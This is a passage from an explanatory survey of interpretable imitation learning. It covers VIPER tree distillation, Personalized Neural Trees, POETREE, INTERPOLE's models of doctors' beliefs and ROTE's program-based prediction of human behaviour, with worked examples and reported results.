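IDIL identified intents less accurately when the demonstrations came from people. Seo and Unhelkar used 66 human demonstrations of a task in which a person and a robot move boxes to a truck together, and kept 22 of them for testing. IDIL identified the intent in 60% of time steps, compared with 38% for Option-GAIL, an adversarial method, and about 20% for guessing. Option-GAIL also did far worse at the task, scoring −200.0 against IDIL's −68.2. But a good task score doesn't show that a model can recognise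 intents. IQ-Learn on its own, which doesn't model intent, scored −65.6, slightly better than the people (−67.6) and IDIL.

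## How is a learned policy turned into readable rules?

InfoGAIL's codes and IDIL's intents sort behaviour into groups, but the policy for each group is still a neural network that nobody can read. Interpretable policy extraction most often produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the situation. For the overtaking driver, the first test might be whether the left-hand gap is over ten metres. If it isn't, the driver goes right. If it is, the next test might be whether there is a lorry in the left lane. Each test is a node, and every path ends at a leaf, which holds an action.

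Modellers can get such a tree by distillation, which trains a network first and then fits a tree to the network's choices, or by training the tree directly. Direct training is awkward because a slightly different threshold usually leaves every prediction unchanged, so it can't rely on the small adjustments that improve a neural network.

### Distilling a network with VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the best-known distillation method for policies. It is a form of DAgger in which a trained network takes the place of the human demonstrator. The network supplies an action for any situation and also Q(s, a), the total reward it expects after taking action a in situation s. V(s) is the value of the action that the network itself would choose. VIPER works as follows:

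1. Let the network act, and record each situation with the network's action.
2. Give each recorded situation the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there.
3. Draw a new dataset from the recorded pairs, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this dataset with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adds the test that best separates the actions.
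5. Let the tree act, label every situation it reaches with the network's action, add these pairs to the earlier ones and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The weights direct the tree's limited number of tests to the situations where mistakes are serious. Suppose the best action is worth 100 points both on an empty road and just behind a slow car. On the empty road the worst action is worth 98, so the weight is 2. Behind the car the worst action causes a crash and is worth 20, so the weight is 80. If 95 of 100 recorded frames show the empty road and five show the slow car, those five make up 400/590, or about 68%, of the new dataset.

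On the video game Pong, with the ball and paddle described by seven numbers, VIPER found a 769-node tree that got a perfect score. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later reported that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

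Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a program can check them. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that never lost in 50 test games. But an automatic proof tool found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so distillation had introduced the fault. The team fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, a repair nobody could have made by editing a network's weights, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

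The weights have a drawback when the goal is to model a person. Always keeping to the left edge of an empty lane doesn't make someone's driving worse, so VIPER would give those frames a weight close to zero. The tree could then leave out the habit and drive just as well, even though the habit might be the easiest way to recognise this driver.

### When the teacher is a log of human actions

A log of human actions lacks most of what VIPER needs. It has no Q-values, and it can't supply the action the person would have taken in a new situation that the tree reaches. There may also be no simulator for the tree to act in.

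Learners that cannot query the teacher do measurably worse, even when the teacher is perfectly consistent. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled trained networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, behaviour cloning gave worse policies than DAgger, which queries the teacher during training. Disturbing the teacher can also help, because its recordings then include recoveries from mistakes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) did this for a pole-balancing task. This is easy when the teacher is a program, but not when the only data are existing records, such as last year's from a hospital ward.

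One workaround is to clone a network from the log and then distil the network. The modeller can query this network as often as necessary, but in situations unlike any in the log, its outputs are guesses about what the person would do. Cloning also changes what the weights measure. When no Q-values are available, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. If the network gives the likeliest of three actions 0.9 and the least likely 0.001, the weight is log(0.9/0.001) ≈ 6.8. If it gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the weight is log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29. With a network cloned from a person, VIPER would therefore give much more weight to decisions that the person always makes the same way than to those where their choices vary.

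The other option is to fit a readable model to the log itself. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) did this in *POETREE* for doctors' decisions, which a modeller can't experiment with. Their method starts with a single test and two leaves, and replaces a leaf with a further test only if this improves predictions on validation data. It then adjusts the whole tree together and cuts off branches that patients rarely reach. Gradual adjustment is possible because the tests are soft during training, so each one sends a patient down both branches with some probability. Such a tree is called a differentiable decision tree. The tree also passes a short list of numbers from each visit to the next to represent the patient's history.

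### Personalized Neural Trees

A single tree for everyone has the same problem as a single network. If half of drivers pass on the left and half on the right, no test of road conditions in the tree can separate the two groups. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) introduced the Personalized Neural Tree, which combines a differentiable tree with a personal embedding, a list of two or three numbers for each demonstrator.

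Everyone shares the same tree, but each person's embedding ω enters it alongside the situation s, so the input is x = [s, ω]. At each node, the probability of taking the "yes" branch is

y = σ[α Σ ψⱼ(βⱼxⱼ − φⱼ)],

where σ(z) is again 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the sum runs over all inputs j. Each input has its own candidate test, with a weight βⱼ and a threshold φⱼ. The selector ψⱼ sets how much that test counts, and α sets how sharply the node switches from no to yes. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree's prediction is the average over all leaves.

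Take a node with three inputs, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with every β equal to 1 and α = 10:

| Input | Value x | Threshold φ | x − φ | Selector ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand gap (1 = 20 metres) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Speed advantage over the slow car | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| One number from the driver's embedding | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The weighted sum is 0.06 − 0.12 + 0.02 = −0.04, and the probability of "yes" is σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. If the "yes" leaf gives passing on the left a probability of 0.9 and the "no" leaf gives it 0.2, the soft tree's prediction for the left is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 for the right.

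Converting the tree to an ordinary one keeps only the input with the largest selector, here the gap, and makes α infinite so that the node always gives a yes or no. The test becomes "is the left-hand gap over ten metres?", and the answer is yes because the gap is 12 metres. Conversion also reduces each leaf to its most likely action, so the ordinary tree predicts the left with certainty.

The rule is now easy to read, but the prediction has changed because the low speed advantage no longer affects it. The hard tree also gives no probabilities, so if a driver passes on the left seven times in ten in some situation, it can only predict "left".

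### Comparing the chosen action with the others

Paleja and colleagues designed the method for people who schedule work in factories and hospitals. When a scheduler picks one of 20 tasks, the method also learns from the 19 not chosen. Suppose someone picks a task due in 10 minutes and 5 metres away over one due in 30 minutes and 2 metres away. The differences, −20 minutes and +3 metres, become an example labelled 1. The reverse, +20 minutes and −3 metres, becomes an example labelled 0. The 19 comparisons from a single choice thus give 38 examples.

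To predict a choice, the model compares each task with all the others, adds up each task's scores and picks the task with the highest total. The rules therefore compare tasks, such as "prefer the task that is due sooner". The method assumes that the person considered and rejected everything they didn't choose. Someone who forgot about a task would appear to have ranked it below the others.

Training adjusts the shared tree and each person's embedding together to predict that person's actions. A second tree learns to recover the embedding from the situation and the predicted action, which encourages the model to use the embedding, much as InfoGAIL's network Q does for its codes. However, an embedding can vary continuously, so the modeller doesn't have to decide how many types of people there are.

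### Results before and after conversion

Paleja and colleagues measured how often each model predicted a demonstrator's action on held-out data. The toy task has two actions and two hidden rules for choosing between them.

| Model | Toy task | Scheduling | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Neural Tree, before conversion | 97.30% | 96.13% | 88.22% |
| Personalized Neural Tree, after conversion | 96.13% | 99.66% | 77.73% |
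| Plain tree given the learned embeddings | 53.66% | 32.85% | 87.85% |
| Tree with pairwise comparisons, no embeddings | not applicable | 45.50% | 75.88% |
| Differentiable tree, no embeddings | 55.28% | 52.35% | 76.70% |
| Plain tree | 55.76% | 32.4% | 74.90% |
| InfoGAIL, offline version | 54.66% | 25.72% | 75.51% |

In the scheduling task, embeddings alone barely helped a plain tree and pairwise comparisons alone helped only moderately, so the method seems to succeed there because it combines the two. The demonstrators were programs that weighed deadlines and distances differently and preferred either high-numbered or low-numbered tasks. These programs followed their formulas exactly, which may be why sharper tests improved the predictions.

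The low score for InfoGAIL is weak evidence against it. The team ran it without the simulator it is built for, because many real workplaces have none. They also gave it only three codes for demonstrators whose preferences varied continuously. The comparison still suggests that InfoGAIL is a poor choice when the modeller has only a log.

In the taxi task, the driver can collect a passenger in the city, where traffic may cause a delay of up to an hour, or in a village, where the wait may be just as long but is unknown until the driver arrives. The models without embeddings all scored between about 61% and 77%. The Personalized Neural Tree scored 88.22%, but conversion removed about nine tenths of its lead over the best of them. A plain tree given the same embeddings reached 87.85%, so a tree could represent what distinguished these people, and the loss came from the way the conversion simplified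 each node.

That plain tree can still be hard to read, because some of its tests can take a form like "is the person's second number above 0.3?", and the second number has no stated meaning. But the number is fixed for any one person, so the modeller already knows the answer to every such test and can delete it. This leaves a smaller tree about traffic and waiting times that applies to that person. Paleja and colleagues still need the soft tree to work out the embedding, the set of numbers describing a person, for a new demonstrator.

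The taxi results are also based less directly on human behaviour than the label "real-world data" suggests. The team asked people to write their strategies as decision trees, discarded 28 of the 98 trees because they didn't complete the task, and generated all the trajectories from the remaining 70. The experiment therefore tests whether a tree-shaped model can recover trees that people wrote down. It doesn't include a driver's lapses and changes of mind, or anything people do but can't state as a rule.

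In a smaller experiment, ten people guided a robot arm by hand through four kinds of table-tennis stroke, and the models predicted the main direction of movement at each moment from six options. The Personalized Neural Tree was right 59.60% of the time, compared with 36.70% for the offline InfoGAIL. The tree's accuracy was still far below what it achieved with programs and written strategies.

More recent work tries to avoid the loss at conversion by training the hard tree itself. The usual technique computes each prediction with the hard test but calculates the adjustments as if the test were soft. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) builds on such a tree because ordinary differentiable trees lose important inputs when hardened. Its trees also give the next several actions, so a user can see a short plan instead of a single step. Longer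 outputs make the trees bigger, but pruning or deepening branches during training cut their size by up to half. The best versions matched neural networks in three of four simulated tasks with up to 80% fewer parameters. However, they learned from rewards and other networks, not from people.

### Fidelity, accuracy and ease of use

Fidelity is the share of situations in which a readable policy chooses the same action as the network it came from. It doesn't measure how well the policy predicts the person. Suppose a network predicts a driver's action correctly 90% of the time, and a decision tree matches the network 95% of the time. The tree could then be right about the driver anywhere from 85% of the time, if it is wrong and the network right in every disagreement, to 95%, if the reverse is true.

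The scheduling results include corrections of this second kind. Accuracy rose from 96.13% to 99.66% when the soft tree was converted to a hard one, so the two trees differed on at least 3.5% of decisions. A perfectly faithful tree would have kept the soft tree's mistakes. An explanation of what a deployed network will do should include such mistakes. Accuracy on the person's own actions matters more when modelling a person, and a paper that reports only fidelity doesn't show it.

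This also affects plain-language explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils a policy into a tree and bases its explanations of behaviour on that tree. If the tree came from a network that imitates a person, an explanation could be wrong because the tree misrepresents the network or the network misrepresents the person. Fluent wording would hide both errors.

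Ease of use has to be tested separately with readers. Pace and colleagues asked five practising doctors in the UK to rate, out of ten, how well they could understand several models. The models predicted whether a doctor would order a brain scan for patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The table also gives each model's AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a visit with a scan above a visit without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

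| Model | Doctors' score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tree that ignores the patient's history | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| INTERPOLE, a model of the doctor's beliefs | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent network with ratings of each input's importance | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The doctors found the plain tree easiest to understand, but it hardly predicts anything. A clear description of a policy the doctors weren't following could do more harm than an obscure one, because readers are more likely to believe it. POETREE does well on both measures, although 0.62 is still a modest score and five doctors is a very small sample.

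The same caution applies to judging doctors' decisions against the tree. In 8.4% of visits, POETREE predicted a scan with at least 90% certainty, but the doctor didn't order one. Pace and colleagues suggest that these cases may reveal flaws in the doctors' decisions. The doctors may also have known something that wasn't in the data, and the tree can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Paleja and colleagues tested more directly whether people could use the models, by asking twenty university students to work out by hand which task a model would schedule, once with a tree and once with a neural network. With the tree, the students were faster and more often correct (p < 0.01 for both), and they rated it easier to interpret (p < 0.05). The test used the smallest possible models for choosing among three tasks, with numbers rounded to the nearest quarter to keep the arithmetic manageable.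 In a further comparison, the trees were not significantly faster to use than another type of network (p = 0.37).

The study shows that people can follow a small tree more easily than they can work through the arithmetic of a small network. It doesn't test whether they understand the person doing the scheduling any better afterward. A student could trace every branch correctly without noticing that this person always does the urgent jobs first.

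### How readers reconstruct a policy

A reader can also learn a policy from well-chosen examples of it. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed 147 people a short summary of a computer agent's behaviour and asked them to predict its actions in nine new situations. The researchers chose some summaries for readers who imitate, which means finding the most similar example and copying its action. They chose others for readers who use inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out the agent's goal and then planning as the agent would.

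In one task, the agent chose between drug treatments for simulated HIV patients, whose blood tests appeared as bar charts. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% of participants described looking for similar charts, and only one described reasoning about what the treatment was for. Participants predicted correctly 45% of the time with summaries designed for imitation and 33% of the time with summaries designed for goal inference, compared with 25% for guessing.

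The other task was a grid of coloured squares, in which the agent sought out some squares and avoided others. 27% of participants described inferring a goal, 15% described imitating, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Accuracy was about the same for both types of summary (38% and 37%). But people who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitating.

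People did much worse than the computer models of readers, which got at least 67% right when the summary suited them. Some participants thought that the agent was heading for the centre of the grid, although the instructions said that it responded only to colour. So a description that informs one reader can mislead another, depending on how they reason and what they notice. This is a reason to test explanations of a user model on the people who will rely on them, such as the nurses who will read a model of a scheduler.

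The agents in this study were programs that pursued a goal efficiently. Readers might be worse at inferring goals from a person's behaviour, which can include habits that serve no goal.

### Large trees and well-chosen features

A decision tree can still be hard to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees limited to 15 levels had about 1,800 tests for each agent, and trees with 20 levels had about 4,200. A reader can find out why the agent took a particular action by following at most 15 or 20 tests, but would have to read all of them to understand the whole policy.

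Kohler and colleagues therefore measure the two kinds of reading separately. They write every policy as plain step-by-step code. The code's running time represents the effort of following one decision, and its length represents the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees run faster than neural networks, but a small network can be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A tree did best on Pong, and a small network did best on a spacecraft-landing task. On the game Seaquest, whose state takes 180 numbers to describe, none of the small policies performed well enough.

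Pruning makes a tree smaller after training. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils a network into a tree and then systematically removes branches. Pruning is of limited use when trees approximate the network badly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree distilled from such a network will perform badly.

Better features often help more than pruning. Suppose a driver brakes whenever a collision is less than two seconds away. That means braking at 10 metres when closing at 5 metres per second, and at 40 metres when closing at 20. A tree that tests distance and speed separately has to approximate this diagonal boundary with many small steps. A tree that takes time to collision as an input needs only one test. In the pole-balancing work, one engineered feature for how urgently the pole needed correcting allowed a tree with only seven levels.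 The tree still jumped between extreme forces in a way that would wear out real machinery. Trees describe choices better than they describe smooth movements such as steering.

*ConceptTree* (2026) extends this idea to robots by having a model convert the raw input into named concepts, which the tree then tests. A user can change one concept and see whether the decision changes. The tree is readable by design, but the conversion from raw input to concepts is not, so a clear rule about whether an object is "reachable" is only as reliable as the model's judgement of what is reachable.

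When a decision tree models a person, the choice of concepts supplied to it partly determines the explanation of that person's behaviour. The tree will use time to collision if that predicts the driver's actions well, whether or not the driver judges anything like it.

### Different trees that fit equally well

Suppose in every recording a driver passes on the right when a lorry is in the left lane, and a lorry is present exactly when the left-hand gap is under ten metres. One tree may test for the lorry and another for the gap. They make identical predictions on these recordings, but different predictions for a van eight metres away or a lorry thirty metres away. Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a slight difference in the data can still determine which of two closely related features appears in the tree. For example, if a Personalized Neural Tree had selectors of 0.41 for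 the lorry and 0.40 for the gap, the resulting rule would mention only the lorry.

Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separately measures how many good models there are, how much their predictions differ and how much they rely on different inputs. As far as we can tell from the recordings, the lorry and gap trees differ only in the inputs they use, so checking their accuracy would never reveal a problem.

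Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found the same effect in policies. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate the behaviour in one dataset, in which a simulated taxi has to complete five trips without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random starting values. An exact check of every situation they could reach showed that 82 of them behaved identically. Even so, an analysis of which inputs mattered most gave different rankings, with the fuel level second in some and the taxi's position second in others.

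These hidden differences mattered once the task changed. Gross and colleagues took five networks that always completed five trips, so an explanation drawn from any one of them would have fitted that behaviour perfectly. When the task required seven trips, one network still always succeeded, another succeeded 94% of the time, a third succeeded 18% of the time, and two always failed.

Two trees can look different but express the same rule, as when one tests for the lorry and then the gap, and the other tests them in the opposite order. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found many such duplicates among the near-best trees for four standard datasets. Merging the duplicates leaves only trees that express different rules.

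A modeller can list the near-best trees, instead of publishing only the best one, and see what they have in common. Listing them used to take a lot of memory and time, even for small trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that regularly finds almost all of them with a small fraction of that memory and time. If every near-best tree tests the gap, the data give some reason to think that the gap, or something closely tied to it, matters to the driver. If half of them test for a lorry instead, the modeller knows to look for recordings with a van.

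The demonstrator may also be able to help choose. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people without technical training teach a program to drive in a racing game by giving instructions and demonstrations. The instructions determine the policy's structure, the demonstrations set its numbers, and the person can review and correct the strategy. In a study with 34 people, this produced more robust policies than ordinary imitation learning and was no harder to use. A driver could similarly settle the lorry question by saying which of the two they look for. But their answer would need checking against new recordings, since people's accounts of their own rules can be incomplete, as the 28 failed taxi strategies showed.

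## Can a model show how a person reaches a decision?

A decision tree links a person's situation to the action they took, but many decisions also depend on what the person has come to believe. A doctor who orders a brain scan is acting on an opinion about the patient formed over several visits. Another doctor with the same notes may have formed a different opinion, and a tree based only on the notes can't express that difference.

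INTERPOLE, Hüyük and colleagues' method for explaining decisions, includes the person's opinion in the model. A more recent approach represents the person's whole decision procedure as a short computer program. Both give explanations that sound psychological, but accurate predictions alone don't show that the explanations are true.

### Beliefs that can be wrong

INTERPOLE assumes that the patient is in one of a few hidden states, such as healthy or diseased. The doctor can't observe the state and instead holds a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After taking an action a, such as ordering a test, and seeing the result z, the doctor moves to a new belief:

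b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) T(s′ | s, a) O(z | a, s′), summing over all states s.

T is the probability that the patient moves from one state to another, and O is the probability of each result in each state. The sign ∝ means the new probabilities still need scaling to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, except that T and O are the doctor's own estimates and can be wrong.

Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor with a mistaken view of a test. The disease neither appears nor clears up during testing, so T plays no part. The test comes back negative for 40% of diseased patients and positive for 40% of healthy ones. The doctor believes that it misses only 20% of diseased patients, and starts out thinking that either state is equally likely. After one negative result, the update gives

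healthy: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

diseased: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Dividing by the total, 0.40, makes the doctor 75% sure that the patient is healthy. A second negative result raises this to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. A doctor who knew the test's real error rates would be only 60% sure after one negative result and 69% sure after two.

### From beliefs to actions

Each action has a centre μ_a, which is a point in the space of possible beliefs. The closer the current belief is to an action's centre, the more likely the doctor is to take that action:

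π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ exp(−η‖b − μ_a′‖²), summing over all actions a′.

The centres divide the space of beliefs into regions, one for each action, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring centres. The number η sets how sharply behaviour changes at a boundary. At η = 0, the doctor acts at random.

Suppose that "test again" is centred at 80% healthy and "declare healthy" at 100%, with η = 20 and no other actions. The boundary is then at 90%. The mistaken doctor would declare the patient healthy 8% of the time after one negative result, 50% of the time after two and 74% of the time after three.

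A reader can check a statement like "this doctor declares patients healthy at about 90% confidence" against their own practice. Hüyük and colleagues also suggest using such boundaries to make vague guidelines precise. For example, a guideline may tell doctors to order a further test if the risk of disease is "significant". If the fitted centres for stopping and for further testing are at 10% and 50% risk, the boundary is halfway between them, so "significant" in practice means a risk of about 30%.

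### Fitting a mind to a record

The records contain actions and results but no states or beliefs. The modeller supplies a list of possible states, and the fitting procedure estimates T, O, the starting belief, η and the centres. It uses a standard method called expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with random values for everything unknown.
2. Use these values to calculate how likely each hidden state was at each visit, given the patient's whole record.
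3. Adjust the values so that the recorded actions and results become more probable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no adjustment helps.

Fitting T and O to the results brings the estimates closer to how the disease really behaves, while fitting them to the actions brings them closer to whatever view of the disease would best explain the doctor's choices. Most earlier methods estimated T and O from the results alone, and so assumed that the doctor understood the disease correctly.

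A reward function could in principle replace the centres, but each adjustment in step 3 would then require a calculation at least as hard as finding the best plan for someone who can't see the true state. With centres, the belief at each visit follows from the previous one by simple arithmetic, and the fitting works much like training a recurrent network (a neural network with a memory).

INTERPOLE recovered the mistaken doctor's threshold of about 90% from 1,000 simulated patients. A comparison method that first estimated the test's real error rates gave a threshold of about 70%. The estimates differ because the doctor tends to stop after two negative results. As calculated above, those results give 90% confidence under the doctor's mistaken beliefs about the test, but 69% under its real error rates.

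Both models reproduce the doctor's habit of stopping after two negative results, but the remedy depends on which model is correct. A doctor with a 70% threshold is too easily satisfied, while one with a 90% threshold is careful enough but needs to learn how often the test misses the disease.

Scores based on behaviour can miss such differences. Hüyük and colleagues also simulated a doctor with a correct view of the test, and compared INTERPOLE with a method that infers rewards from the same records. The two methods predicted almost equally well when the doctor would stop, with average errors of 5.38 and 5.42. But the reward method's estimates of the doctor's beliefs were more than 40 times further from the truth.

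These simulations favour INTERPOLE because the simulated doctors reasoned exactly as the method assumes. In the test with the mistaken doctor, Hüyük and colleagues also supplied the correct starting belief, T and η, because they had found that the starting belief and O could otherwise compensate for each other. For example, a doctor who starts 75% sure that the patient is healthy, and thinks that a negative result multiplies the odds by only 1.7, also reaches 90% after two negative results. Nobody can supply a real doctor's starting belief, so beliefs are ambiguous in much the same way as rewards.

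### Brain scans for Alzheimer's disease

For their study of real decisions, first published in 2021, Hüyük and colleagues used the records of 1,737 patients from an Alzheimer's research database. The patients had visits every six months. After the researchers removed visits with missing scores or long gaps, 1,626 patients remained, typically with three visits each. The hidden states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. At each visit the doctor saw a dementia rating and decided whether to order an MRI scan, which shows the size of the hippocampus, a brain region.

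With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one diagnosis. A patient's history becomes a path through the triangle. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the fitted policy strongly favoured one. A scan at the third visit then moved the belief to near-certain impairment. A scan 12 months earlier might have revealed this. The same pattern appeared in 6.5% of all patients and in 9.3% of those over 75.

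The model can also calculate how the belief would have changed if a scan had shown something else. By this measure, about 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the belief much.

INTERPOLE predicted decisions about scans about as well as an uninterpretable recurrent network. Its AUROC was 0.60 and the network's was 0.61, while two reward-based methods scored 0.51 and 0.54. However, both INTERPOLE and the network did little better than guessing, which scores 0.5, and Pace and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.44 for INTERPOLE on the same kind of decision. A model that predicts this weakly is a poor standard for judging that a diagnosis was late.

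Nine clinicians from four countries compared ways of presenting the model. All nine preferred the belief path to a table of the patient's tests and results. Seven preferred decision regions to a reward function as a description of the policy. They were judging which picture best expressed a given hypothesis, so their answers measure how clear the pictures were, not whether the hypothesis was true. One clinician liked the triangle but said the hypothesis it illustrated was false. The clinician thought that doctors order an MRI to rule out other causes of impairment, and that the patient's worsening dementia rating had already revealed the diagnosis.

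This objection also applies to the list of states. A doctor who orders a scan to rule out a tumour is acting on a belief that no point in the triangle can represent. The model can only attribute the scan to doubt about whether the patient has normal functioning, impairment or dementia. Another clinician pointed out that cognitive decline is gradual, and that the triangle wrongly suggests a direct route from normal functioning to dementia.

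Hüyük and colleagues defend the list by arguing that doctors themselves think in these categories, so the model doesn't need the true states of the disease. They also say that INTERPOLE only describes how a person is effectively behaving and doesn't identify their real intentions. This is a more modest claim than the phrase "the doctor's beliefs" suggests.

### Behaviour as a program

People often predict each other without thinking about beliefs at all. To predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing, it is usually enough to know the routine "wait for the green light, then go". Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a method called ROTE that looks for such routines and writes them as programs. It works as follows:

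1. Give a language model the recorded situations and actions, and have it write a short Python program that would act in the same way. Do this 30 times.
2. Give each program a prior probability, based on how likely the language model was to write that text.
3. Run each program on the recorded situations, and raise or lower its weight according to how often it chooses the person's action.
4. Replace programs that match almost nothing with new ones.
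5. Run the programs on the current situation, add up the weights behind each action, and predict the action with the highest total.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The programs are meant to choose one action in each situation, but people make mistakes, so ROTE allows for an error rate ε. The program's action gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε = 0.1, so each action that doesn't match gets 0.1/5 = 0.02. Someone moves left five times. A program that patrols from wall to wall has a prior of 0.3 and matches all five moves. A program that walks to the nearest green block has a prior of 0.7 and matches four, because at the last step the block was above the person. The weights are

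patrol: 0.3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.177

green block: 0.7 × 0.9⁴ × 0.02 ≈ 0.009.

After scaling, the patrol program has a probability of about 95% and the green-block program about 5%. If the patrol program now chooses left and the green-block program chooses up, the combined prediction is 86% for left, 6% for up and 2% for each remaining action. One mismatch overturned a prior that favoured the green block by more than two to one. ROTE can therefore work with short records, provided the language model has written a suitable program.

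### Acting out a script

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE on computer characters that followed ten hand-written scripts in a small grid of walls and coloured blocks. Some scripts were simple patrols, and others involved fetching blocks. When predicting up to ten steps ahead, the best version of ROTE was right 52% of the time, compared with 34% for a language model that predicted the actions directly and 20% for a method that inferred goals and beliefs.

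ROTE's programs also transferred to new surroundings. After observing a character for 20 steps, ROTE predicted its next ten actions in a different grid, using the same programs with the same weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still more accurate than every other method. Once the programs exist, predicting another step takes little computation because it only requires running them again.

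Ten people then played the same game. The best version of ROTE predicted 33% of their actions up to ten steps ahead, and the best of the other methods based on language models predicted 18%. Random guessing among six actions would get about 17%, so ROTE was the only one of these methods that did much better than chance.

Another 25 people saw three recordings of a player, which ROTE did not have, then watched 20 steps of a new recording of the same player and predicted the next five. On average, ROTE was about as accurate as they were. It was better at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down. People were better at recognising a clockwise patrol and at predicting someone who was moving all the blocks of one colour to a corner. People seem to have an advantage where it helps to know what the player is trying to do.

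However, Jha and colleagues had given each player the ten scripts to act out, though not the code. The study therefore shows that ROTE can partly recover routines that began as programs, even when people perform them imperfectly, but not that people follow programs when nobody has given them one.

The household simulator was a more varied test, with 19 possible actions such as picking up an object or exploring a room. ROTE predicted 54% of the next actions, compared with 33% for a language model predicting them directly. But the characters doing the chores were language models, so this result is weak evidence about people.

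Even when ROTE predicts accurately, its programs may not describe the player well. One sample program for the grid picks up a block if it is standing on one and otherwise moves in a random free direction. In another example, a character was patrolling, but ROTE's written summary described it as exploring at random without a strategy. The combined prediction can still be right despite a few such mistakes because it draws on many programs, but someone reading a single program to learn about the player could be misled.

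### Strategies that people discussed

A program is better supported as an account of someone's reasoning if the person has also said what they were trying to do. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) includes this kind of evidence. In its first experiment, 58 pairs of people repeatedly chose spaces in a virtual car park. Each of the six spaces had a colour and a price, which changed from round to round. Both players paid heavily if they chose the same space and got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. The pairs could plan by text chat before the first round and again halfway through.

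A language model turned each pair's messages and choices from the first half into five programs. The most common strategy, which 23 pairs used, was to find the cheapest space whose colour appeared at least twice and then choose from that colour. The best-fitting programs averaged 0.66 for the second half, on a scale where 1 means the program predicted every choice. Programs that trained annotators wrote for some of the pairs averaged 0.56, and choosing at random scored 0.045.

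Not all of the remaining errors are faults in the programs, because people sometimes departed from the strategy they had agreed on. A program can describe that strategy accurately and still mispredict someone who forgets whose turn it is.

Yu and Thompson then taught three of the strategies to 674 new pairs and used programs to see which parts the pairs kept. In one strategy, the partners took turns having the cheapest space. Some pairs simplified this by giving the same partner that space every time, which is easier to follow but less fair. Among pairs in which both partners had learned the same strategy and could talk again halfway through, 59% kept it intact. An accuracy score could show that a pair's behaviour had changed, but the programs also show which step the pair dropped.

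### Mistakes as altered programs

Mistakes can reveal more about reasoning than correct answers, because fewer ways of thinking lead to a particular wrong answer than to the right one. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the person has to apply the rule to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept every edited program that produced the person's answer.

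This worked for 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts, after likely mouse slips and simple copies were removed. The programs often describe understandable mistakes. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

Many of the programs have this form. Among mistakes on the original puzzles that fit some but not all of the examples, 41% fit the first examples shown and 17% fit the last. People may settle on a rule early and not check it against the rest. But puzzle designers may also put the simplest examples first, and an oversimplified rule would fit those anyway. We can't tell from the programs which explanation is correct.

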